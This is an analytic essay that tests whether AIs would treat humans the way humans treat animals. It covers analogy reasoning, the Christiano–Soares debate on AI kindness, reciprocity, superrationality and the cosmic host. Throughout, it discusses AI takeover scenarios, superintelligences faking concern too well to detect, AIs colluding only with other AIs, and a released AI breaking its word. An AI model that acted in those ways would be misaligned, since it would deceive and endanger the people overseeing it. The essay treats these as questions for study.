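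Nicholas Agar argued in 2013 that a moral status higher than that of persons is probably possible. Stones have no moral status, mice have some and persons have more, so it would be surprising if the series stopped at the level humans have reached. On his view, our inability to describe the next level is no evidence against it, since a mouse couldn't describe personhood either. He concluded that people should avoid creating beings with this higher status, because it might be permissible to sacrifice humans for their benefit. The two known increases in status are only weak evidence that a third is possible, though Buchanan can't rule it out.

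Thomas Douglas, also writing in 2013, thought Buchanan's answer failed and offered another. If beings of higher status existed, it might become permissible to harm ordinary humans in more situations. But the new beings would have more protection than anyone has now, so the overall distribution of protection need not be worse. This may reassure someone judging the world as a whole, but it is little comfort to a human who wants to know whether an AI may sacrifice her.

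Schwitzgebel leaves the question open for AI. He imagines an AI capable of a trillion times more pleasure than any human, and another whose achievements and relationships are as far beyond our understanding as cryptocurrency is beyond a sea turtle's. He asks whether rescuers should save such beings before humans, as they would save a baby before a dog, or whether humans should count as their equals. *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015) suggests that intuition is a poor guide here because moral thinking assumes that members of the moral community have roughly equal abilities, with special provisions for animals, infants and people with severe mental disabilities. Without that assumption, moral thinking can go badly wrong.

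An advocate who wants to protect both pigs and humans has a reason to prefer Singer's principle of equal consideration. Under that principle, a human's pain counts as much as an AI's equal pain, however bad the human is at mathematics. Someone who says pigs count for less because they are less intelligent can't use this defence, and has to hope that the AI sets the highest threshold below human ability.

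## Test the prediction drawn from how humans treat animals

An advocate who can't show that AIs ought to care about humans can still predict how AIs will behave. The pattern claim is that AIs will treat humans as humans treat animals, because in both cases one side has far more power than the other. The prediction could come true even if AIs had no moral views, so it doesn't matter here whether pain or reasoning makes the better moral boundary. But the claim rests on an analogy, and most similarities between two things are no evidence that they are alike in other ways.

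### How an argument from analogy works

In an argument from analogy, we take two cases that share some features and infer that a further feature of one, the source, also belongs to the other, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

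In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out such arguments in a table with one column for each case. Horizontal relations are the likenesses between the columns, such as Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations connect the features within a column, such as any link between having a moon and supporting life. Reid got his horizontal relations right, but he had no good reason to think moons make a planet habitable. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, and she rejected an analogy if the two cases were known to differ in something essential to the cause.

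Paul Bartha's later account is less strict. The arguer must first show a clear connection, though not necessarily a causal one, between the shared features and the further feature in the source. The arguer must then give some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. In the pattern claim, the shared feature is a large gap in power and the further feature is harsh treatment. An advocate therefore has to show that the gap leads humans to treat animals harshly and that it could affect AIs in the same way.

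Listing more similarities is no substitute for testing the prediction. An advocate could add that AIs will think faster than humans, as humans think faster than pigs, and that humans won't understand the AIs' plans. Both claims may be true and still not help her predict what the AIs will do.

Some analogies deserve attention even when nobody knows why the shared features go together. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve likenesses between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, then guessed that lightning would share a thirteenth feature and be attracted by pointed metal. He couldn't explain the connection, but he could propose an experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between analogies that make a conclusion probable and analogies that only show it is worth investigating. The comparison with animals easily shows that its conclusion is worth investigating.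 But nobody can safely test that conclusion as Franklin tested his guess, so an advocate who wants to show that it is probable needs to know more about how the features are connected.

### The determination rule

Davies and Russell (1987), in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, asked what someone must already know to draw a conclusion about one case from a single other case. In their example, John and Bob own 1982 Ford Mustangs of the same model, with the same engine and in the same condition. If John's car is worth $3,500, Bob's is probably worth about that too. If John's car is red, Bob's could still be any colour. The first inference is good because a car's model, age and condition determine its price but not its colour. Similarity can't explain the difference, since the cars are equally similar in both inferences.

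They called this kind of knowledge a determination rule. If F stands for the features that do the determining and G for the feature they determine, the rule is:

∀x, y: F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y)

In words, any two cases that agree on F also agree on G. When the features are simple yes-or-no properties, P and Q, the rule becomes:

(∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x)) ∨ (∀x: P(x) ⇒ ¬Q(x))

This means that either everything with P has Q or nothing with P does, so one example with P is enough to show which.

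A person can know the rule without knowing the answer. A newcomer to Britain may know that all first-class stamps cost the same but not know the price until she buys one. If she already had the price list, she would learn nothing about the price from buying a stamp. Davies and Russell thought a good account of analogy had to let the observed case add information that the person didn't already have.

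*Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* objects that determination rules make reasoning by analogy purely deductive. Once someone accepts the rule, the conclusion follows, so any doubt has to be about the rule. This is a fair complaint about a theory of how people think, but the same feature helps someone checking an argument, because the advocate has to state her rule and anyone can then look for exceptions.

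### Pets and farmed pigs

In the pattern claim, x and y are each a pair of parties, one stronger than the other. F is the gap in power between them, and G is how the stronger party treats the weaker. The rule then requires the same treatment wherever the gap is the same. If this were true, an AI with as much power over humans as humans have over pigs would treat humans the way humans treat pigs on farms.

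Pet dogs are an obvious exception. A family decides what its dog eats, when it goes out, whether it breeds and when the vet puts it down, and a farmer has the same power over a pig. Pigs don't seem less intelligent than dogs. But a dog may live in the family's home for twelve years, while a pig usually goes to slaughter at about six months.

The gap in power between people and an animal doesn't determine how people treat it. Rabbits show this more clearly than a comparison of dogs and pigs, because the gap between people and dogs might differ slightly from the gap between people and pigs. People keep rabbits as pets, farm them for meat, test chemicals on them and shoot them as pests, though the species and the gap in power are the same in each case.

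The advocate could fall back on a rule with exceptions. Davies's *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) gives a statistical version of determination called uniformity, roughly the chance that two cases that agree on F also agree on G. In the earlier counts, 97% of the farm animals and pets were on farms, so the chance that two picked at random are both on farms or both off them is 0.97² + 0.03², or about 94%. Among farm mammals, pets and children, the share on farms was 63%, so the chance is 0.63² + 0.37², or about 53%, barely better than a coin toss. So the weaker rule is good or useless depending on which weaker beings the advocate counts, and even the 94% describes only cases in which the stronger party is human.

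### What else would have to match

Another repair is to add factors to F until it separates the dog from the pig. Four seem to explain most of the difference.

| Weaker party | Useful as | Cost of kindness | Affection | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet dog | Company | Food and vet's bills | Strong | Cruelty is a crime |
| Farmed pig | Meat | Dearer pork | Rare | Often exempts common farming practices |
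| Mountain gorilla | Tourist attraction | Land that farmers want | From a distance | Strict protection |
| Human under a superintelligent AI | Unknown | Probably a tiny share of its resources | Unknown | Whatever the AI obeys |

Usefulness should matter to an AI too, since any agent with goals has a reason to use what serves them. But people farm pigs to get pork, and it is hard to think of anything that a superintelligence could get only from captive humans. A human equivalent of the pig farm is therefore unlikely, though humans still wouldn't be safe. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and cars had replaced them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, say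 they think a superintelligence would have better options than keeping humans as workers, trading partners or pets.

An AI might give up very little by being kind. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap so that sunlight could still reach Earth, it would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the energy it could collect. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77.18. Arnault would refuse, although he would never notice the loss.

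This shows that a low price isn't enough, because the rich party also has to want to pay it. But after the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, Arnault's family and company pledged 200 million euros to repair the cathedral. People who refuse a stranger's request may spend far more on something they care about, so what matters is whether AIs would care about humans.

Affection for humans would help, but nobody knows whether AIs would feel any. Humans are quick to love creatures with big eyes and a helpless manner, probably because their own babies have both, and they spent thousands of years breeding dogs to be good company. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He suggested that developers try to give AIs something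 like a mother's instincts. If affection is what matters, his advice is sensible and a forecast based on how humans treat pigs is premature.

Law depends partly on the other factors. Dogs, for example, have legal protection because people who were fond of them voted for it. Humans also differ from animals in that they already own property, make contracts and can sue. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should worry less about whether AIs share their values and more about whether AIs obey the same law. AIs that need courts to settle their own disputes might leave human property alone, because taking it could weaken the system they rely on. That protection would last only as long as the AIs found it too difficult to exclude humans from the system.

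With all four factors included, the rule is much more believable. If two stronger parties gain and lose the same things, feel the same affection and obey the same laws, they will probably behave in much the same way. But the last row of the table is mostly unknown, so the rule can't yet produce a forecast.

### Gorillas, chickens and wolves

Stuart Russell, who wrote the 1987 paper with Davies, later made one of the best-known comparisons between animals under humans and humans under AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he observed that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and that gorillas now have only the future humans allow them. His "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines.

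Russell's comparison is about who decides, which makes it much stronger than the pattern claim. Pet dogs, farmed pigs, rabbits and gorillas fare very differently, but humans make the important decisions for all of them. So pets are no longer counterexamples if G is "who decides" instead of "how the weaker party fares". City rats come closer to being a counterexample, since people have been trying to get rid of them for centuries, but few people who worry about AI would be reassured by the prospect of living as rats do.

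Russell's gorilla problem is that gorillas have no say in whether humans protect them, so it doesn't predict cruelty. There are just over a thousand mountain gorillas, and their numbers have risen because people decided to protect them.

Other people do use animals to predict how humans would be treated. Harari's warning about cows and the bond market was about understanding, but in *Homo Deus* (2016) he suggested that anyone who wants to know how superintelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary humans should start with how humans treat animals. He admitted the analogy was imperfect, but thought it the best model people can observe rather than just imagine. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2019 documentary that humans are fond of animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway. Hinton said in 2025 that people should ask a chicken if they want to know what life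 is like when you aren't the top intelligence.

Others start with the same gap but expect a gentler outcome. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Jones (2026) describes his two dogs, which are well fed, have good healthcare and do no work. Their ancestors were wolves, which hunted and took risks. Jones thinks some of those wolves came closer to human campfires for warmth and scraps, and he asks who is now choosing to sit beside AI's campfires. He also considers cats, which live with humans but keep more independence.

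The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* goes further and argues that domestication is far more likely than extinction. It suggests that relations between AIs and humans would resemble the way humans turned fierce wolves into loyal companions. But humans domesticated only some wolves and hunted others to extinction in Britain and across much of western Europe, so the history of this one species supports both forecasts.

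### One millionth of human resources

In 2023 the AI safety researchers Soares and Paul Christiano debated the same evidence more carefully. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares argued that concern for all kinds of beings is part of what humans happen to value, and that AIs won't acquire it automatically. Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, replied in the comments. A later post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, reprinted much of the exchange because its author thought the disagreement was unresolved.

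Christiano treated the human record as a reason for hope. By "kindness" he meant caring about whatever weak agents exist and helping them get what they want, and he measured it by the share of resources an agent would spend on doing so. He thought humans collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources this way. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Christiano found it striking that they were so sure AIs would be a million times less kind than the only smart species anyone has observed.

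His figure for humans is easy to believe. The world economy produces over $100 trillion a year, so a millionth is a little over $100 million. One American charity, the ASPCA, takes in more than that every year to help animals. A trillionth of the world economy would be about $100.

Christiano's claim is compatible with the existence of pig farms because it concerns tiny amounts of kindness. He said that humans kill cows because it helps them achieve something else, and that they wouldn't do it for arbitrarily small reasons. An AI that was only as kind as humans are to cows might spare humans who were hardly in its way but still remove them if it wanted their land badly enough. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He was objecting to people who put the chance of death after a takeover close to 100%.

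He also considered the objection that one kind species is too little evidence. A calculation with invented numbers shows why he wasn't impressed. Suppose someone is 99% sure that kindness is rare and occurs in one smart mind in a thousand. She gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that it is common and occurs in half of them. If the first smart mind she examines turns out to be kind, the probability that kindness is common rises from 1% to:

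(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

One observation has nearly reversed her opinion, but the calculation treats humans and AIs as random members of one class, "smart minds". If the right class is "minds of animals that raise helpless young", human kindness may be almost no evidence about AIs. When Christiano and Soares argued about cows and fish, they also disagreed about the reference class.

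A related objection is that Christiano asked whether AIs will be kind only because humans happen to be kind. Christiano agreed that the objection would apply to asking whether AIs will like art, because only a species that liked art would think to ask. But he argued that any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will spare it, whether or not the species is kind.

### Kindness that the weaker party doesn't want

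Soares doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into beings that understood friendship. A kind AI might similarly prefer an improved version of humans to existing humans. He also pointed out that "satisfying the preferences of weak agents" could mean many things. An AI might grant people's wishes literally, in which case only the most careful people would survive. It isn't clear how an AI should satisfy a baby's preferences, or whether it should let the baby grow up.

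Christiano thought this made kindness sound much harder than it is. When ordinary people try to help a creature and find that it hates the help, they try something else. He thought a few utilitarians might press on, but most people would ask the creatures they meant to help whether they wanted to be killed, and wouldn't kill them if they said no. In his view, an AI would only have to avoid doing things humans considered as bad as death, without working out what they would want after centuries of reflection. Another commenter asked why the worst case wouldn't be to leave the weaker beings alone.

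Soares replied that the beings might approve of every step and still end up somewhere they would have hated at the start. Teenagers, for example, sometimes have foolish philosophies, and some would commit to one permanently if they had the power. This danger is real, but it is different from everyone being killed for raw materials. During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards thinking that a superintelligence with unintended goals might alter existing humans instead of killing them.

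Human history gives Christiano's reply limited support. Colonised peoples, unlike animals, could explain what they objected to, and they were still ignored. Between about 1910 and 1970, Australian governments took many Aboriginal children from their families despite the parents' clear objections, and officials often said it was for the children's own good. The policy shows that powerful people can believe they are helping while they ignore what the weaker side is telling them. It doesn't refute Christiano's narrow claim, because it didn't kill everyone.

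Other commenters challenged the animal example more directly. One said he loathed factory farming, would spend a large part of his resources to end it and wished chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. If an AI felt the same about humans, it might treat every living person decently and let the species die out. Another suspected that concern for beings that happen to exist would disappear on reflection, because a very powerful agent could always create better ones. Christiano answered that this was a claim about human nature, and he didn't believe that people who reflected longer would lose 99% of their kindness.

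A third asked why an AI with a trillionth of its preferences devoted to kindness wouldn't have another trillionth devoted to enjoying its enemies' suffering. Humans have that preference too. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want, and disputed only the idea that it wouldn't care about them at all. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI's indifference would be enough to destroy humanity.

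Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the disagreement in the online supplement to their 2025 book. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* compares an AI preserving humans to people conserving nature. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or give anaesthetics to animals that parasites are eating alive. Because they have other wishes too, they would preserve an edited version of nature. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them as well.

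The supplement lists other ways a small amount of caring could go wrong. The AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might decide that all life forms count almost equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Humans would then be protected in principle but hugely outnumbered, as they would be under a rule that counts every insect's pain.

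Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not forecasts. They think caring about humans in the right way is a narrow target, though not an impossible one. In principle, they say, someone could point an AI at whatever humans are trying to do, without listing every human value. But a list of bad outcomes doesn't show how likely each one is, and several of these outcomes would require an AI that understood human complaints and ignored them. Christiano's view that caring usually includes listening seems plausible for mild kindness between humans, but nobody has shown that it holds for AIs.

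### Evolved kindness and human text

The evolutionary objection is that humans are kind for reasons that don't apply to AIs. Christiano summarised Yudkowsky's version. Human ancestors needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly, so they developed a general tendency to be nice to people around them. They understood other people partly by feeling what those people felt. Religion and a belief in moral facts also played a part. And evolution had little time to remove all this after humans became clever enough to calculate when kindness would benefit them. On this view, aliens might have about a 5% chance of being kind and AIs almost none.

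*Niceness is unnatural* describes one of these conditions. People can often tell when someone is only pretending to care, and pretenders tend to do worse as a result, so in human society people benefit from really caring in a way that others can check. A superintelligent AI dealing with humans might not face that pressure, since it could probably fake concern too well for humans to notice.

Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes humans look less exceptional. Humans might be an extreme case if kindness depended on one lucky accident, but luck tends to average out when ten separate causes add up. For example, one die in six shows a six, but ten dice average five or more only about three times in a thousand. Other species would have their own mixture of causes, and Christiano saw no reason to think theirs would produce much less kindness.

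The chances humans had to develop kindness support Christiano's argument only if AIs have such chances too. An AI has no childhood, no relatives and no neighbours who might later refuse to share food with it. But Christiano thought AIs could become kind in other ways, because developers train them to behave in ways people like, people expect them to seem kind, and they learn by imitating humans, many of whom are kind.

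Yudkowsky answers that training for a behaviour doesn't reliably produce the desire behind it. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found high-energy food and had children, and their descendants invented ice cream and condoms. An AI that developers reward for seeming kind might likewise end up wanting something that only resembled kindness during training. Christiano thought the same argument should have predicted that human kindness would disappear in modern conditions, and it hasn't. But he accepted that evolution shaped humans mostly before they were clever, while developers keep training AIs as they become clever. If kindness were a serious disadvantage during that training, it would eventually disappear.

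Probably the best reason to think that the history of human kindness matters to AIs at all is that they will learn from what humans wrote. But an advocate who relies on this reason has switched to the inheritance claim. Her original claim was that AIs will behave like humans because they have as much power over humans as humans have over pigs.

It isn't obvious what copying humans would involve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Copycat, a computer program that solves puzzles about letters. If someone changes "abc" to "abd", how should you change "ijk" in the same way? Most people answer "ijl", because they think the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. But someone could answer "ijd", because they think the rule is to replace the last letter with "d".

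Most humans put humans first, and an AI that learned from them could copy this in two ways. It could also put humans first, in which case people would be safe however they had treated pigs. Or it could put its own kind first and treat weaker kinds as humans do. The pattern claim assumes the second, but the record of what humans did to animals fits both.

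## Test the argument from reciprocity between stronger and weaker beings

An advocate can answer the charge of gerrymandering by using the class "beings weaker than the agent" instead, where the agent is whoever decides how to treat the others. A pig belongs to this class when a farmer is deciding, and the farmer would belong to it if AIs became more powerful than humans. This class is arguably more relevant than "other animals" because the worry is about what the strong do to the weak.

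Reciprocity gives a reason to exclude a washing machine from the reference class, even though it is also weaker than its owner. People want a stronger being to give weight to their interests, and a washing machine has no interests. The reference class is therefore "weaker beings that have interests". It includes pigs when humans are deciding and humans when AIs are deciding, but it leaves doubtful cases such as insects unresolved.

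The reciprocity claim also depends on a link between how an agent treats weaker beings and how stronger beings will treat that agent. Without that link, belonging to the same class as pigs doesn't give anyone a selfish reason to be kind to them.

### The values of whoever controls the AI

In the forum post that drew the objection about video-game characters, "generalized veganism" means an ethics under which the strong protect the powerless. It would cover humans and newly created beings as well as animals.

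The author argues that rulers now allow ordinary people some freedom partly because they fear revolts and need skilled workers. A group that controlled the most capable AIs would have neither reason, so other people would keep only the freedom that the group wanted them to have even when it gained nothing in return. Farm animals are already in this position, since they can't resist and have nothing to offer in exchange for their freedom. The author takes people's treatment of them as a guide to what the powerful do when nothing restrains them.

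Upgrading humans with the same technology wouldn't solve the problem, according to the author. Some people would gain more than others and could use their greater intelligence to get further ahead. They could also create new beings that had no power or allies from the start, much as farmers breed animals.

The author's reply about video-game characters made clear that this argument is about AI inheriting values, not about a bargain with an AI. It gives people a reason to care about the values of those who will control AI. But a person with no influence over those people wouldn't make herself safer by giving up meat.

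One commenter suggested that builders might instead align a superintelligent AI with the flourishing of every member of *Homo sapiens*. Such an AI might look after pets and wildlife for people's sake, without giving each animal moral weight of its own. It would know that humans are omnivores and wouldn't expect them to match its kindness. The author accepted that this was possible but asked what powerful people were likely to build.

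That is the right question, but farms are poor evidence for answering it. Many people who eat pork would be horrified to see anyone treat a child like a pig, so they already draw the line that the commenter proposed. Powerful people's treatment of humans who couldn't resist them, such as slaves and prisoners, is better evidence for the author's fear.

Another commenter thought human virtue would make no difference, because people would survive only by not building such an AI or by solving the technical problem of building it correctly. The author replied that people need both virtue and a technical solution. A third person said that virtue might be evidence of a good outcome without causing it. Some decision theorists think such evidence can be a reason to act. On their view, an agent could have reason to be kind because its kindness is evidence that it will be treated well.

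### Seneca's rule and recurprocity

The idea of treating inferiors as one hopes to be treated by superiors is much older than AI. In the first century, the Roman philosopher Seneca gave this advice about slaves in Letter 47 of his *Letters to Lucilius*. He pointed out that masters and slaves could change places. One master had put his slave Callistus up for sale, and Callistus later became a powerful official at the emperor's court. Seneca had seen the former master standing outside Callistus's door while other visitors went in.

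Seneca also gave the moral reason that slaves are human beings who are born, breathe and die like their masters. He complained that masters used them like beasts of burden, which suggests that he was not extending the rule to the beasts, though they are also weaker than their owners. "Treat your inferiors well" doesn't specify which inferiors count, and Seneca's reason limits them to humans.

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Jean-Paul Van Belle applies a similar rule to a series of AIs. A superintelligent AI that treats humans well may expect, or at least hope, that its more capable successor will treat it well. That successor can hope for the same from the AI after it. Van Belle calls this "recurprocity", a blend of "recursive" and "reciprocity", and regards it as a special case of the Golden Rule.

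Van Belle rates his confidence in recurprocity as "high", but he describes his ratings as subjective and says that no empirical evidence supports any principle on his list. He gives the same rating to an opposing "gradualist" principle, under which beings grant fewer privileges and resources to species they consider less sentient. Both could be true of an AI that treated humans decently but put itself first, but the list does not show which principle would prevail if they conflicted.

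It is also unclear why the successor should care how the first AI treated humans. Callistus remembered who had sold him, but the successor would have no such grievance against an AI that had mistreated only humans. Van Belle's AI needs a reason to think that its treatment of humans affects, or at least indicates, how its successor will behave.

### Cooperation between agents who think alike

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed one such reason in 1983. He argued that people who reason the same way should cooperate even if they can't communicate or enforce an agreement, and he called this superrationality. The "super" refers to including others, not to exceptional intelligence. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies the idea to agents in distant parts of a very large universe.

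Oesterheld adapts a game of Hofstadter's. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply with C or D without consulting one another. Sending C gives each of the other nineteen people $2, and sending D gives the sender $5. Each person receives $38 if everyone sends C, but only $5 if everyone sends D. Yet each person is $5 better off sending D, whatever the others do.

The letter adds that the organiser chose the players because they think alike about such puzzles. If the other nineteen were exact copies of one player, she could expect $38 from sending C and $5 from sending D. C can also be the better choice when the match is imperfect. If her choosing C makes each of the others more likely to choose C by an amount r, her expected gain is 19 × $2 × r, or $38r, which exceeds the $5 she gives up if r is more than about 0.13.

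Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because her letter can't affect what the others send. People carry umbrellas more often on rainy days, but nobody can keep the street dry by leaving an umbrella at home. Defenders of superrationality answer that the players, unlike the umbrella and the weather, share a line of reasoning, so a player who works out what it is rational to do also works out what the others will do. Philosophers still disagree about this, and an advocate who uses the argument has to take a side.

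Superrational cooperation can benefit weak parties that gain little from ordinary trade, because it doesn't require each party to have something to offer. Oesterheld argues that an agent should help other cooperators even if they can't help her, because her decision may correlate with the decisions of agents who can help her but whom she can't help. Suppose an AI could help humans, and a much stronger AI could help the first one. If the two AIs reason alike, the first AI's decision to help humans is evidence that the stronger AI will help it, whether or not the humans repay anyone.

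This is the most developed version of the reciprocity claim, but it gives a person little reason to stop eating meat. Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few implications for how agents on Earth deal with one another, because they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices. For example, someone who wants to know whether an AI will be kind can learn more by testing it than by considering whether she eats meat herself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists later work on the subject, now called "evidential cooperation in large worlds", but says it is not one of the organisation's current research priorities.

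### Superintelligences that do not know their rank

An agent has more reason to protect the weak if it might turn out to be weak itself. *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a short story by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, uses this idea. A newly built superintelligence realises that it is almost certainly not the first in the universe, and that an older one could destroy it. It simulates the older one, which had the same fear when it was new. They agree that whichever is stronger will protect the other's values as long as this isn't too inconvenient.

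In a simpler case from the story, two civilisations are a thousand light years apart. When one builds a superintelligence, it can't yet know whether the other already has. Without a deal, each AI has a 50% chance that the other will destroy it and everything it values. With a deal, each is nearly certain to survive, and the stronger one gives up a little.

A commenter on the story pointed out that this assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each additional star is worth less to an AI than the one before. An AI that valued every star equally would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to the certainty of half of it. A smaller concession doesn't help. If the winner gives the loser 1% of the universe, each AI can expect 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 1%, or 50%, the same as without a deal. So an AI like this gains from a deal only if it avoids some other loss, such as the damage from a war.

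An AI might also agree to such a deal before it knew its rank and then learn that it was the strongest. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), which Alexander published on April Fools' Day and presented as speculation, discusses a puzzle with the same structure. God tells you that he tossed a coin. If it had landed tails, he would have given you $1,000,000, but only if he had predicted that you would pay him $5 after heads. It landed heads, and he asks for the $5.

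Before the toss, being someone who would pay after heads is worth ($1,000,000 − $5) / 2, or $499,997.50 on average. After the coin lands heads, paying just costs $5. A superintelligence that knows it is the strongest is in the same position as someone who has seen the coin land heads. It will protect weaker beings out of reciprocity only if it keeps commitments that no longer benefit it, or acts on commitments it would have made before it knew it was the strongest.

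In the same post, Slate Star Codex imagines superintelligences across many universes merging their values in a pact. The superintelligences might give weaker members more weight than those members' power would earn, because any of them could have been weak. The pact covers entities willing to join, and mortals might get provisional membership by acting on the merged values in their own universe. Pigs can't do this knowingly, so they would depend on members who happened to care about them.

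In a more sober proposal, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that humans probably share the cosmos with a "cosmic host", one or more very powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. These beings could be advanced civilisations, the makers of a simulation, or gods. They might have norms, which they could coordinate on by modelling one another's choices. Bostrom argues that humans have prudential and moral reasons to respect any such norms and to build AIs that do so too.

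Most of these are reasons to defer to stronger beings. But Bostrom also says that a passenger strong enough to shut a train window may have a moral reason to leave it open for the others. Nobody knows what the cosmic norms are, so nobody knows whether they would protect the weak. Bostrom lists several ways the host might share out influence, including one vote per person and one vote per joule of free energy. A species with little free energy would have little influence under the second.

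*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a later critique, argues that the idea needs better support because it assumes that advanced AIs and aliens would have particular motives and think in similar ways. Bostrom himself notes that some prudential reasons for following norms depend on uncertainty that a better informed civilisation might not have. For example, an AI that became sure it had no stronger rivals would no longer have a reason to fear them.

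### When kindness would pay

A simple condition shows what has to be true for kindness to weaker beings to benefit an agent:

q × r × B > c

Here q is the chance that the agent will meet a stronger one, and r is how much more likely the stronger agent is to treat it well if it has been kind to weaker beings than if it hasn't. B is how much the agent gains from being treated well rather than badly, and c is how much it loses by being kind, in the same units.

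Suppose an AI puts q at 0.1, B at 1,000 and c at 2. If r is 0.05, the expected benefit of kindness is 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000, or 5, which is more than c. If r is 0.01, the expected benefit is 1, which is less than c. The two are equal when r is 0.02. These numbers are invented, but they show that an AI could be right to fear stronger agents and still expect no net gain from being kind to humans.

The most doubtful term is r. It could be above zero because the stronger agent inspects the weaker one's record, because it learned its values from the weaker one, or because the two reason alike. A causal decision theorist would ignore the last reason. It could also be below zero, for instance if the stronger agent disapproved of spending resources on creatures it considered worthless.

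Higher stakes make the condition easier to meet. If B is 1,000,000 and the other numbers stay the same, r has to exceed only 0.00002. An advocate could say that her life is worth at least that much more to her than bacon. But she would still need a reason to think that r is positive for her, and that giving up bacon is a kindness a stronger agent would respond to.

### Where each agent would draw the line

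The original class objection applies here too, because r depends on which weaker beings an agent has to be kind to. Suppose there are pigs, humans, an AI stronger than humans, and a second AI stronger than the first, and that all four have interests. The table shows who would protect whom if everyone followed the same rule.

| Rule: protect | Humans protect pigs | First AI protects humans | Second AI protects first AI |
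|---|---|---|---|
| All weaker beings that have interests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only beings at one's own level or above | No | No | No |
| Only beings that can follow the argument for cooperating | No | Yes, but not infants | Yes |
| Only AIs | No | No | Yes |

If the first AI draws the line just below itself, it will not have to protect humans, but a stronger second AI that reasons the same way will draw its own line above the first AI and exclude it. Reciprocity therefore rules out this most selfish boundary, at least for an agent that expects stronger agents to copy its reasoning.

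The argument from reciprocity doesn't rule out a reference class of "only AIs". If AIs extend moral concern only to other AIs, the first AI gets the protection it wants without doing anything for humans. A commenter on the Slate Star Codex story described a similar policy, in which an AI could make peace with any other AIs it met but conquer civilisations that hadn't built one yet, to prevent new competitors. The commenter called this the "market collusion" theory of AI. Companies that fix prices also cooperate with one another without benefiting their customers.

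To prevent this, the story has the older AI demand protection for any civilisation that might have created it. Its younger brother therefore agrees not to interfere with any planetary system where a sentient species lives or could evolve. This would keep alien machines away from Earth's pigs, but it wouldn't stop a farmer from slaughtering them. Such species are also protected because they might build a superintelligence, a reason that doesn't apply to pigs on a farm.

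The class of beings that can follow the argument is the most serious rival because there is a reason to choose it. Superrational cooperation works only between agents whose decisions correlate, and a pig doesn't decide how to treat others by thinking about what similar agents would do. Oesterheld titles one section "Only helping superrational cooperators helps you superrationally". If that is right, the best-developed theory of reciprocity gives no direct reason to help pigs or babies, and perhaps none to help the many adults who would find the argument absurd.

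An advocate could reply that nobody knows how high a stronger agent would set the bar for moral concern. Humans might seem as incapable of real reasoning to a superintelligence as pigs seem to humans. Anyone who might fall below the bar has a reason to want a lower one, and "beings that have interests" is about as low as it could reasonably go. This is a good reply for humans, who might well fall below the bar, but it is weaker for the superintelligence whose kindness they would need, because a superintelligence has more reason to be confident that it would pass any test of reasoning.

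### Agents that cooperate only when it pays

Nate Soares objects to the idea that advanced decision theory would make AIs friendly. The agents he discusses consider how their choices are connected to other agents' choices and predictions. A paperclip-making AI of this kind would cooperate with a similar agent if doing so led to more paperclips. But it would normally take all it could from a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock would "cooperate" whatever the AI did.

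Soares thinks humans would usually be like the rock. Suppose they plan to release an AI only if it would give them half of the reachable universe. They understand some of its code and estimate a 50% chance that it will keep its word. They release it because those odds seem better than their other options. But they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, so the AI gains nothing by keeping its word. To make a real bargain, they would have to know what it would do after its release. Soares thinks that people who understood minds that well could probably build a friendly AI instead.

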